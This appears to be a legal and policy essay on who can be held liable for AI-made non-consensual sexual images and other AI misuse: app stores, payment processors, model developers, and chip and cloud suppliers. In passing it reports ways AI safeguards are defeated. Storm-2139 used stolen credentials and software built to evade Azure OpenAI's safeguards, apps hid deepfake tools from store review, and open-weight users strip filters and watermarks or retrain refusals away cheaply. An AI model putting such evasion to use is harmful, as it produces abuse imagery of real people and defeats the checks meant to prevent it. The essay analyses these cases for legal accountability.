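Apple and Google both ban nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, looked for them three times in 2026. Its testers uploaded AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. The testers used free features where available and otherwise relied on the templates an app displayed. The group reported the results in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, its follow-up *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026).

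| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where testers looked | Searches such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 search terms | First 15 results for 14 search terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Nudify apps found | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
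| Apps' lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed after the group or reporters asked | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | Some by each; no totals |

In October the testers added search terms such as "AI video generator" and "AI photo editor", which bring up popular general-purpose apps, so the thirtyfold jump to $3.9 billion in six months does not mean that the trade grew that much. The revenue figures, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover everything an app has ever earned, including from people who used it only for ordinary photo editing. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) presents the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but the apps earned it. The stores take up to 30%, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion.

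The January and April counts also included apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or similar clothing, which may break the stores' rules but does not meet AB 621's definition of nudity. In a narrower test, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swapping apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that 109 of them could make fake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts. This seems to be a common defect in an ordinary product rather than the work of a few rogue sellers.

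### The July letters and Section 230

In July 2026 Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. TechSpot reports that the makers advertise the apps mainly for face-swapping, and that the letters accuse the two companies of "aiding and abetting" by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share of the money. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 days. Apple soon said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

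The "primary purpose" definition may not cover apps like these, so Chiu may have to prove knowledge directly. He seems to be preparing for that in his letters. *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that the letters say the companies had been on notice for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases. That timing roughly matches the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025), which announced letters from dozens of attorneys general to search and payment platforms.

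If sued, Apple and Google would rely on Section 230, which AB 621 expressly leaves intact. In 2026, courts held that Section 230 barred claims over scam apps in Google's Play store and over material on Apple's iCloud. An appeals court had reached a similar result in *Diep v. Apple* (2024), where customers who lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app argued that Apple should have kept the app out of the App Store. The court answered that deciding what to carry is a publisher's job.

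Chiu's emphasis on payments may get around this. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let claims go ahead against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style apps, reasoning that handling payments is not publishing. If other courts accept the distinction, San Francisco could seek penalties from a store for handling a nudify app's payments, but perhaps not for listing the app. In theory, a store could comply by refusing the payments and still offer the app as a free download.

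### Apps that change after approval

Some developers fixed their products when the stores or reporters contacted them. Two apps that had produced nudes in January produced only bikini pictures by April. A developer in Tokyo, whose app used xAI's Grok model to generate images, told the Tech Transparency Project that he had not known it would make such pictures. He tightened the settings, renamed the app and kept using Grok.

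Other developers set out to deceive the stores. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that investigators traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. The apps offered language lessons or workout coaching but showed some users a hidden deepfake tool. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports that Apple removed 19 of the apps.

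Apple's explanation is plausible, but it shows the weakness of checking apps only before they go on sale. In Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), three senators asked whether Apple and Google can recognise repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval. Arriving through an explicit advertisement was one way to unlock the hidden tool, so a store could catch some of these apps by following the advertisements as a customer would. Apple had tightened its rules against hidden features in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on that month's findings.

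Removing an app or hiding it from searches also has a limited effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that by June 2026 the usual search terms no longer brought up nudify apps in either store. In October, both stores were blocking "nudify" and "undress", but the Tech Transparency Project still found its 135 apps, mostly by using blander terms. Removed apps kept working on phones that already had them.

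Advertisers return just as easily. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Hong Kong maker of one nudify app in June 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company ran more than 87,000 advertisements on at least 135 Facebook pages. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 more for nudify websites between February 2026 and the summer. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, though often after people had seen them. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* found that an operator whose advertisements Meta had blocked had already placed 330 more through other pages and accounts.

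Chiu also wrote to Meta in September 2026. His letter, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), concerns 332 advertisements, 298 of which led to AI image or video apps. It relies on a federal duty to report such material and on California's unfair competition law, and does not mention AB 621. Cutting off advertising might not reduce visits to the biggest websites by much. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, display advertisements brought 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular sites and social media brought 3.6%, while over half came from people who went straight to the site. The figures don't show how those people learned the address.

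### Removing the picture itself

Closing every nudify service would not take Maya's picture offline. The Take It Down Act, a federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Maya has to sign the request, identify the picture and state that she did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements on platforms, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

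The duty mainly affects sites that host users' posts. It probably doesn't cover a nudify service that sends a picture privately to its customer, or the store that sold the app. So a platform can obey the Act while the service that made the picture keeps operating.

The Act encourages platforms to remove pictures, because it protects them from liability if they take down a lawful picture in good faith but may penalise them if they leave up an unlawful one. It does not give the person who posted the picture a way to object. Some wrongful removals may be acceptable in order to get Maya's picture down in two days, since most will do little harm. The harm is greater when someone uses a false request to suppress a news photograph.

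### Card processors and Civitai

Card companies can force changes without a statute or court order. Civitai is a website where people share image models and add-on files that adapt a model to a particular style or face. In spring 2025, its card processors objected to some of its sexual content. Civitai tightened its rules in April, but in May it still lost card payments and banned models and images of real people.

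The ban removed a large supply of tools for making fake nudes of particular women. It also removed harmless portraits of celebrities and of people who had agreed to appear, because Civitai did not try to separate these from the rest. Within weeks, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned files to Hugging Face, often under names that did not identify the person. The processors' pressure changed Civitai, which had staff and lawful customers to keep, but many of the files survived elsewhere.

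Nudify websites have less to lose and more ways to be paid. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many display familiar card logos but send customers through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some accept Telegram Stars, the messaging service Telegram's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. After a card processor cuts off a site, the same customers may therefore still pay it indirectly with the same cards.

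### British orders against suppliers

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, a court decides whether to cut off a service. If a service keeps breaking its duties under the Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask the court for a service restriction order, which makes other companies stop providing it with support such as payment processing, advertising or search listings. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order, which makes internet providers or app stores block the service. Normally the service must have ignored an Ofcom decision or penalty first, but Ofcom can go straight to court if the risk of harm justifies it.

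As with the German blocking orders, the supplier need not have done anything wrong. Unlike a card processor in California that receives Maya's email, it also does not have to decide whether an accusation is true. This should reduce over-removal, since a supplier has no reason to drop customers unless a judge has named them. But an order names particular services, and an operator can open a new site faster than Ofcom can bring a case.

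Ofcom's powers also fit nudify services imperfectly. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, one of the companies against which Chiu expects a default judgment, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for making fake nudes of women. The fine does not seem to have deterred other operators. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 163 of the 181 sites it studied appeared to be accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

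### The Berlin notice about DeepSeek

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, turned to the app stores to act against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose popular chatbot app has many lawful uses. The app sends users' data to China, and Kamp considered the transfers unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that the data would have protection equivalent to the EU's. In May 2025 she asked the company to stop the transfers or withdraw the app from German stores. It did neither, and a fine would have been very hard to collect in China, so in June she notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

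A notice under that Act requires a store to assess the complaint promptly but leaves the decision to the store. Months later, Apple and Google still offered DeepSeek in Germany. Their inaction is easier to defend than a failure to remove a nudify app, because the wrong in a nudify app is obvious, whereas deciding whether DeepSeek's transfers are lawful requires assessing Chinese surveillance law and the company's contracts. Under the Act, a notice gives a company knowledge only if a careful reader could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If a court or regulator had issued a binding order, Apple and Google would not have had to judge the transfers' legality themselves.

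DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores in Italy in January 2025 as the data protection authority began to investigate. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads that February after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy and a way for users to refuse some uses of their data. DeepSeek could return because it had a lawful version of its product to offer, and a dedicated nudify service has none.

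Even a complete app store ban would have left DeepSeek's website working and its model weights free to download. The weights don't raise Kamp's concern about data transfers, because someone who runs the model on a computer in Berlin sends nothing to China. Downloadable image models, however, are a large part of the problem with nudify services.

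## Model developers and users who cannot be found

A nudify app often runs on an image model that another company trained. If the app's owner and user are both anonymous, the model's developer may be the only company in the chain with a known address and enough money to pay damages. A victim who sues the developer has to connect its decisions to a crime someone else chose to commit. American plaintiffs are trying several ways to do this, most of them in a single lawsuit.

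### The suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told a Tennessee teenager that someone she knew was sharing fake sexual images of her online. Police arrested the acquaintance that month. He had images of at least 18 other girls and had traded some of the images in Telegram groups for sexual material showing other children. In March 2026 three of the girls sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In their complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), they blame the company's Grok model.

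The perpetrator reached Grok through another company's app, which the complaint does not name. The girls' lawyers believe, but do not yet claim proof, that the app's owner had bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers generated every picture. The lawyers call the app a "cut-out" that let xAI profit from illegal images while trying to avoid liability for them.

The plaintiffs amended the complaint in July 2026, and Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that two more women joined. One, Jane Doe 4, says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a photograph of her at about age 11. The plaintiffs also added Stability AI, which publishes the open-weight Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant and alleged that the app in the Tennessee case relied on its tools. The original complaint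 had attributed that app's pictures to Grok. An app can use more than one model, but a court will want to know which one made each picture.

| | SpaceXAI | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | On the company's servers, the plaintiffs allege, even when requests came through an app | On any computer the app's owner or user chose |
| What the developer could see | Requests and pictures, though perhaps only the app's account | Normally nothing |
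| Main accusation | It advertised "spicy" content and omitted safeguards that competitors used | It trained early models on data that included abuse images, and later weakened its safeguards |

Police identified the perpetrators in all five plaintiffs' cases, so anonymity is not the main reason for this suit. Jane Doe 4's stepfather died two days after police charged him, and the other perpetrators are unlikely to have much money. The plaintiffs also want better safeguards, which only the developers can build into their models. But they propose to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs someone altered in this way, and many of those people will never learn who did it.

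SpaceXAI may have made one perpetrator harder to find. American companies must report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Jane Doe 4 alleges that the company sent one report about her, without the generated images or her stepfather's internet address, and then ignored investigators who asked for the address. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say this delayed the investigation by weeks. According to Michigan Public, the center has said that many companies send reports with too little information to act on, because the law did not require more.

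Stability AI says it has "implemented robust safeguards". SpaceXAI did not answer reporters' questions about the amended complaint, but it has acted as though users are responsible. In July it filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly made child abuse images with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). It also denies liability in a British lawmaker's suit over fake images of her (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*).

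By early December 2026, no court seemed to have ruled on whether the Jane Does' claims could go to trial. The rulings in a separate class action, which women brought against xAI in January, were procedural. Mealey's *Grok Deepfake Plaintiffs May Proceed Anonymously, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge let those plaintiffs stay anonymous. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas.

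### Negligence and the criminal in between

A negligence claim requires a duty of care as well as carelessness that caused harm. American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from criminals, but it does require people to take care when their own acts create a danger. A shop that sells a kitchen knife generally owes no duty to someone the buyer stabs, but a locksmith who leaves the master key to a block of flats on the front step may well owe one to the tenants. The Jane Does say that releasing Grok without ordinary safeguards was more like leaving out the key than selling the knife.

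Causation raises two questions. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer publishes an image model without a filter, and 100 people use it to make abuse images. A filter would have stopped 60 of them, but the other 40 knew how to remove it. A court can find out which group a user belonged to if police catch him, but otherwise his victim has only the proportions. At 60% she might just persuade a court that a filter would probably have protected her, although judges dislike deciding cases on statistics alone. If a filter would have stopped only 40 of the users, she would lose, and so would all the other victims whose abusers remain unidentified, even though a filter would have protected 40 of them.

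The court then asks whether the user's crime breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Judges once held that a deliberate crime broke the chain almost automatically. Under the modern rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that ignores a broken lock cannot escape liability just because the burglar acted on purpose. The rule helps the Jane Does, since their complaint is that xAI should have expected people to make such images. It would help Ruth less. The speech model's developer could foresee voice-cloning scams, but it had included a watermark, and she would have to identify another reasonable precaution that would have stopped a group able to retrain the model.

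Ruth also lost only money. Most American courts do not allow a negligence claim against a stranger for purely financial loss, even when causation is clear. The Jane Does seek damages for emotional harm, and courts restrict those claims too, though less severely.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Much of the earlier scholarship preferred strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that foundation models do too many different things for a narrower rule to fit, and that negligence takes better account of benefits that the developer does not collect. Hamdani objected to strict liability for internet providers for this second reason.

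Ramakrishnan qualifies this defence by proposing two changes to negligence law. The first is that courts should allow claims for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The second is that they should adopt the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. Under that doctrine, if a bottle of lemonade explodes on the shelf, the injured shopper need not show which step in the factory went wrong. Similarly, if a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

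The malfunction doctrine would fit the claim against SpaceXAI closely, because a human artist who made the Jane Doe images would be committing a serious crime. It fits Ruth's claim poorly, since an actor who imitates a stranger's voice without knowing why has not obviously done wrong, and the group had altered the model by then.

Ramakrishnan also thinks tort law has a defect that better rules cannot fix. The threat of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because doing so creates evidence for future plaintiffs. The article therefore calls for regulation before harm occurs, which would let government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating and reducing risks. The concession that liability is not enough is hard to avoid, since outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover what frontier models can do.

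### Defective design

Product liability shifts attention from the developer's conduct to the model. In many states, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. That is difficult if the alternative is hypothetical, but Stability AI had released one. According to the plaintiffs' account in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a filter, but its training data included child abuse images, which made it easier for other developers to build versions without the filter. They say version 2.0 had stronger safeguards, which the company relaxed in later releases after users complained that the model was prudish.

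If this is right, the plaintiffs can point to version 2.0 as proof that a safer design was possible. Stability AI could answer that few people wanted it. Michigan Public cites academic research that found version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later model produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The company could add that people could keep using version 1 anyway, because Stability AI could not recall copies already downloaded. This last argument defends the later releases better than the first release, which put those copies into circulation.

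Unlike a negligence claim, a design claim also requires a product, and courts have only begun to decide whether AI software is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan warns that product liability may not cover several important activities, including open-source releases and a company's internal use of its own model.

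The maker of an ordinary product can often escape liability if someone substantially altered it after sale. Some courts make an exception for alterations that the maker should have expected. That exception works against open-weight developers, who publish their models so that people can alter them and should therefore expect retraining. But a court might distinguish between expecting people to adapt a speech model to Portuguese and expecting a gang to use it for fraud.

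### Treating the developer as the maker

The Jane Does avoid the issue of the intervening crime in their boldest argument, which is that xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed the images because its servers made them and sent them to the app. A federal statute known as Masha's Law lets victims of such crimes sue for their losses or a fixed $150,000. If a class of 2,000 people proved their claims and chose the fixed sum, SpaceXAI would owe $300 million.

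The underlying crimes require knowledge, which is hard to prove if SpaceXAI's servers made a picture without any employee seeing it. The plaintiffs answer that the company knew Grok was producing this kind of material and kept selling access. General knowledge was not enough for aiding liability in *Taamneh*, and *Cox* required intent for secondary copyright liability. Neither case decides what Masha's Law requires, but a court may be wary of treating a company as the knowing producer of an image nobody there knew about. The advertisements for "spicy" content would help show that the company wanted sexual images, but not that it wanted sexual images of children.

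Virginia and Oregon chose a simpler theory when they sued over Grok in November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. A false statement about safety is the company's own wrong, so a state does not have to trace a particular picture to a particular user. A developer that made no claims about its safeguards would face little risk under this theory, though Oregon's second claim might still apply.

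### Section 230 and generated output

SpaceXAI might also argue that Section 230 bars the claims. The statute protects a service only against claims over information from "another information content provider", and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When someone uploads a girl's school photograph and Grok returns a sexual image, the user supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok made the image. On a natural reading of the definition, Grok's developer is at least partly responsible for creating it.

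Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees with that reading. Reason quotes him as saying that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense." The main counterargument is that a model only rearranges material that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this, at least when a chatbot invents a false accusation. It cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also write by rearranging words they have come across. Volokh's other strong argument is that immunity for the developer would leave a person defamed by a chatbot with nobody to sue, because the user did not write the statement either.

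Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, wrote in April that no AI company had seriously tested the defence in such a case. OpenAI could have raised it when a radio host sued over an embezzlement scandal that ChatGPT had invented, but the company won on ordinary defamation grounds instead. Tran suspects that companies avoid the question because they could also lose their free speech defence if a court ruled against them.

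The closest decisions concern advertising. In March 2026 a federal court in California refused to apply Section 230 to fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook, because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to write them. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts the Facebook ruling with a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The two rulings are consistent if protection depends on whether the AI helped to create the unlawful material or only moderated what others had written.

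A developer that is denied Section 230 protection may have to wait years to appeal. In August 2026, Judge Nguyen (2026) held for the appeals court in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it this protection. The decision binds the California court hearing the Jane Does' case, so SpaceXAI could have to hand over internal documents and perhaps go through a trial before it can appeal the Section 230 question. The suit's trafficking claim may also fall within Section 230's exception for some trafficking claims.

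Congress could decide directly whether AI companies have immunity for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny them that immunity, but Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

Section 230 is less relevant to Stability AI. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer isn't using an online service, and the main accusation is about how the company built and released the model, not what it published.

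### What an open-weight developer can still do

The complaint in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* lists the precautions it describes as standard for image generators. Most depend on the developer controlling the servers, as the table shows.

| Precaution | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sexual images out of the training data | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk until someone retrains the model on such images |
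| Train the model to refuse | Stops many requests | Fairly modest retraining can undo it |
| Screen requests and finished pictures | Stops many more, and the developer can keep improving it | The user can delete the filter |
| Add a watermark | Helps to trace pictures | The user may be able to remove it |
| Report offenders to the authorities | Possible | The developer has nothing to report |

An open-weight developer has to do nearly all its safety work before release. It can filter the training data, hire testers to retrain the model as a criminal would, and first offer the model only on its own servers for a few months to learn how people misuse it. If testers can restore a dangerous ability in an afternoon for $50, the developer knows its refusal training will not stop a determined user, and it has to decide whether to release the weights anyway.

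Cleaning the data can prevent lawful uses as well as harmful ones. The plaintiffs argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children. If they are right, the only safe open-weight image model is one that cannot produce sexual images at all, and artists who would use them lawfully would lose that ability. Some of the users who complained about version 2.0 had lawful purposes. The choice is harder for speech models, because copying the voice of a consenting patient who is losing the ability to speak takes the same capability as copying the voice of Ruth's grandson.

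Courts could reasonably expect more of a developer whose model has a narrow, severe and well-known misuse that cleaning the training data would reduce. They have less reason to hold the speech model's developer liable for harm caused by a group that removed the model's watermark, unless the developer ignored a better protection that would have survived retraining.

A third party often alters the model before the primary wrongdoer uses it. An uploader known only by a nickname might retrain Stable Diffusion to make nude images, and an app owner in another country might then install that version. The uploader is more to blame than Stability AI, but is as hard to find as the app's owner. If the law moves responsibility from the original developer to the last person who modified the model, victims may again have nobody to sue.

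### Criminal liability in the United States and Germany

American prosecutors would find it hard to convict a developer of aiding a user's crime, since they must usually prove that the developer wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security cites the managers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, as people who left such proof. Their staff rewrote advertisements to disguise what they were selling and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. An AI developer would face similar legal risk if its staff taught customers how to get abuse images past its filters. Selling everyone the same general-purpose model is very different, and a senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets but described the law as neutral between technologies.

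Prosecutors could instead charge a developer for its own recklessness, which does not require intent to help anyone. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. Just Security suggests that an AI developer might face charges if it had similarly specific warnings of serious harm and refused to adopt well-known safeguards. However, Knoller was holding the leash, and no human criminal came between her and the victim.

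German law reaches further. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed the same hypothetical cases, then resolved their disagreements. In each case, someone deliberately uses an AI model to make child abuse images. The computer scientists on the team varied the facts, such as where the model runs and who modified it.

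They concluded that the user is the main offender but that whoever is responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime. Companies cannot commit crimes in Germany, so the accused would be an individual, such as a chief executive or a researcher. Carelessness is not enough for guilt, but German law recognises conditional intent, which covers someone who sees that a crime may happen and accepts the possibility. A developer with weak safeguards might meet that test without wanting anybody to make such images.

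Several of the study's conclusions should worry developers who rely on distance or paperwork:

- Hosting the model outside Germany is no guarantee of protection. German prosecutors can pursue some child abuse offences even when everything happened abroad and no German took part.
- Terms of use that forbid abuse images do not protect the developer, and may help to prove that it foresaw them.
- Safeguards must meet current standards when the user gets access. For a hosted model, that means at every request. For a downloadable model, it means at the moment of download, even if the developer published it years earlier.
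- If someone else modifies the model, responsibility mainly moves to the last modifier, but the original developer may still be liable.

The download rule is severe. A university might publish a model in 2026 with the best safeguards then available and deposit it in a permanent archive. Someone who downloads it in 2030 would get safeguards four years out of date, and the archive may not let the researchers replace or remove the file. The study therefore recommends archives that can delete dangerous models. The conclusion about terms of use is also awkward if a court takes it far, because a developer should not be worse off for telling people not to commit a crime. It is more persuasive as a warning that a ban counts for little without a technical safeguard.

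Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to prefer hosted models, because a host can update its filters, remove illegal images and cut off offenders. Hosting probably lowers the overall risk, but it also adds some risks. A host may learn about the abuse and must then act quickly. If it knowingly keeps the images, it may commit a further offence, and if it knowingly sells users' histories that contain them, it may become a main offender. A developer that hosts a model and ignores what it sees could be in a worse position than one that published the weights with good safeguards.

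The team knew of no German prosecution of an AI provider, and other lawyers may read the statutes differently. But an earlier case involving an internet provider is a reason for caution. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used its service to reach child abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year.

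### The dispute in Washington

Tran explains that the White House, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of 20 March 2026, advises against letting states penalise developers when other people break the law with their models. The White House argues that conflicting state laws would make the United States less competitive and that AI development needs a single national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework is a recommendation and would take effect only if Congress passed a statute.

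Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties were instead pushing in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, covering both makers and users. The senators argue that liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents and other harms.

Both sides have a good argument for some cases. A developer that hosts its model can often stop a user with little effort, and the White House's rule would remove one of its reasons to do so. The senators' argument is much weaker for a downloaded speech model that criminals have altered, because liability could affect only what the developer does before release. Criminal liability would also need a clear list of what a developer must do, because without one, engineers could face prison if a jury later disagreed with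 them about a filter.

The White House's line is difficult to draw in practice because, as Tran points out, a claim about bad design can also be a claim about a user's crime. The Jane Does would say they are suing over a defective model, while SpaceXAI would say the suit is over what perpetrators did with it. The exception for child safety laws might save some of the Jane Does' state claims, and a limit on state law would not affect their federal statutory claims. Ruth has no such statute to rely on. If Congress adopted the framework, Ohio probably could not make the speech model's developer pay for her loss.

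Tran expects state legislators to respond with narrow, specific duties that are easier to defend. California already requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and a company without one breaks the law even if no user is harmed. Developers could more easily challenge broader duties, such as continuous monitoring for new kinds of misuse, as liability for other people's conduct.

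### Microsoft and the Storm-2139 group

Some developers can find the users themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. They belonged to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Some members built software to evade the service's safeguards and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

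The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and gave investigators new evidence. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members of the group began speculating about who the defendants were and blaming one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to Microsoft to implicate other members. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

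Microsoft had advantages that most victims lack. The group had broken into Microsoft's service, so the company had its own claim and did not need to prove that anyone had helped someone else cause the harm. It also had technical records, specialist investigators and enough money to sue people who might never pay. Naming a man in Iran does not bring him before a court in Virginia, but the seizure was useful even if no defendant ever appeared.

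The women in the pictures gained less, because they were not parties to the case and an order protecting Microsoft's service does not compensate them or remove images already in circulation. A victim who wants to bring her own suit against the user needs the developer's records, and Jane Doe 4's allegations describe what can happen when a developer does not hand them over. The case for making a developer that hosts its model pay is stronger if the developer could have identified the offender and failed to help. Ruth could not make that argument against the speech model's developer, because the group ran its own copy and the developer had no records to disclose.

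## Chip sellers and cloud companies under export controls

The Larkvoice group left no records with the speech model's developer, but it still had to rent processors from someone. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful processors, though for military reasons rather than to protect people like Ruth. American export controls hold a seller within the law's reach responsible for a buyer outside it, and they apply before anyone is harmed.

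### When a seller counts as knowing

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs most of these controls. Anyone who ships an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence, and can face a civil penalty for shipping without one even if the mistake was honest. A broader ban applies to people who sell, finance, store, transport or service controlled goods, but only if they know that someone has broken the export rules with those goods or is about to. Banks and freight companies can therefore be liable as well as sellers.

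Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. This differs from *Cox*, where knowing about customers' piracy was not enough without intent. But the export regulations require knowledge about a particular transaction. A chip maker may be sure that some of its chips reach China illegally, just as the gun makers knew that some dealers supplied cartels, but this alone does not make every sale a violation.

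The bureau uses the term "red flags" for signs that the general risk may apply to a particular customer. A seller may normally take the customer's word unless it sees a red flag. It then has to ask questions until it has a good explanation, and it may not tell its sales staff to avoid the subject.

Suppose a reseller has 200 new overseas customers, and 10 of them plan to send their chips on to China. Any one sale has a 5% chance of diversion, which is not high. Suppose also that eight of the 10, and eight of the 190 honest customers, have no website and can't say where they will install the chips. A sale to one of those 16 has a 50% chance of diversion. The regulations don't say what chance of diversion counts as high, so a cautious reseller might refuse all 16, turning away eight honest customers along with the eight smugglers.

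A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The bureau can also ban a company from exporting, which a large manufacturer would fear more than the other penalties. A reseller with few assets has little to lose from a fine or a ban, but its owner could still go to prison.

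### One server on its way to Shenzhen

Suppose a chip maker in California sells eight chips to a server maker in Texas, which builds them into a $300,000 server. A reseller in Los Angeles buys the server and ships it in January 2027 to a data-centre company in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner. That company sends it to a firm in Shenzhen that designs missiles.

| Who | What it does | When it is liable |
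|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells the chips to Texas | Only if it knew of a planned violation, because a sale within the United States needs no export licence |
| Server maker | Sells the server to Los Angeles | The same |
| Reseller | Ships the server to Malaysia | If it had no licence, whatever it knew |
| Freight company and bank | Carry and finance the shipment | Only if they knew |
| Malaysian company | Sends the server to Shenzhen | If it had no licence, because American rules still apply to the server abroad |
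| Shenzhen firm | Buys and uses the server | If it knew of the violation, though no American court is likely to reach it |

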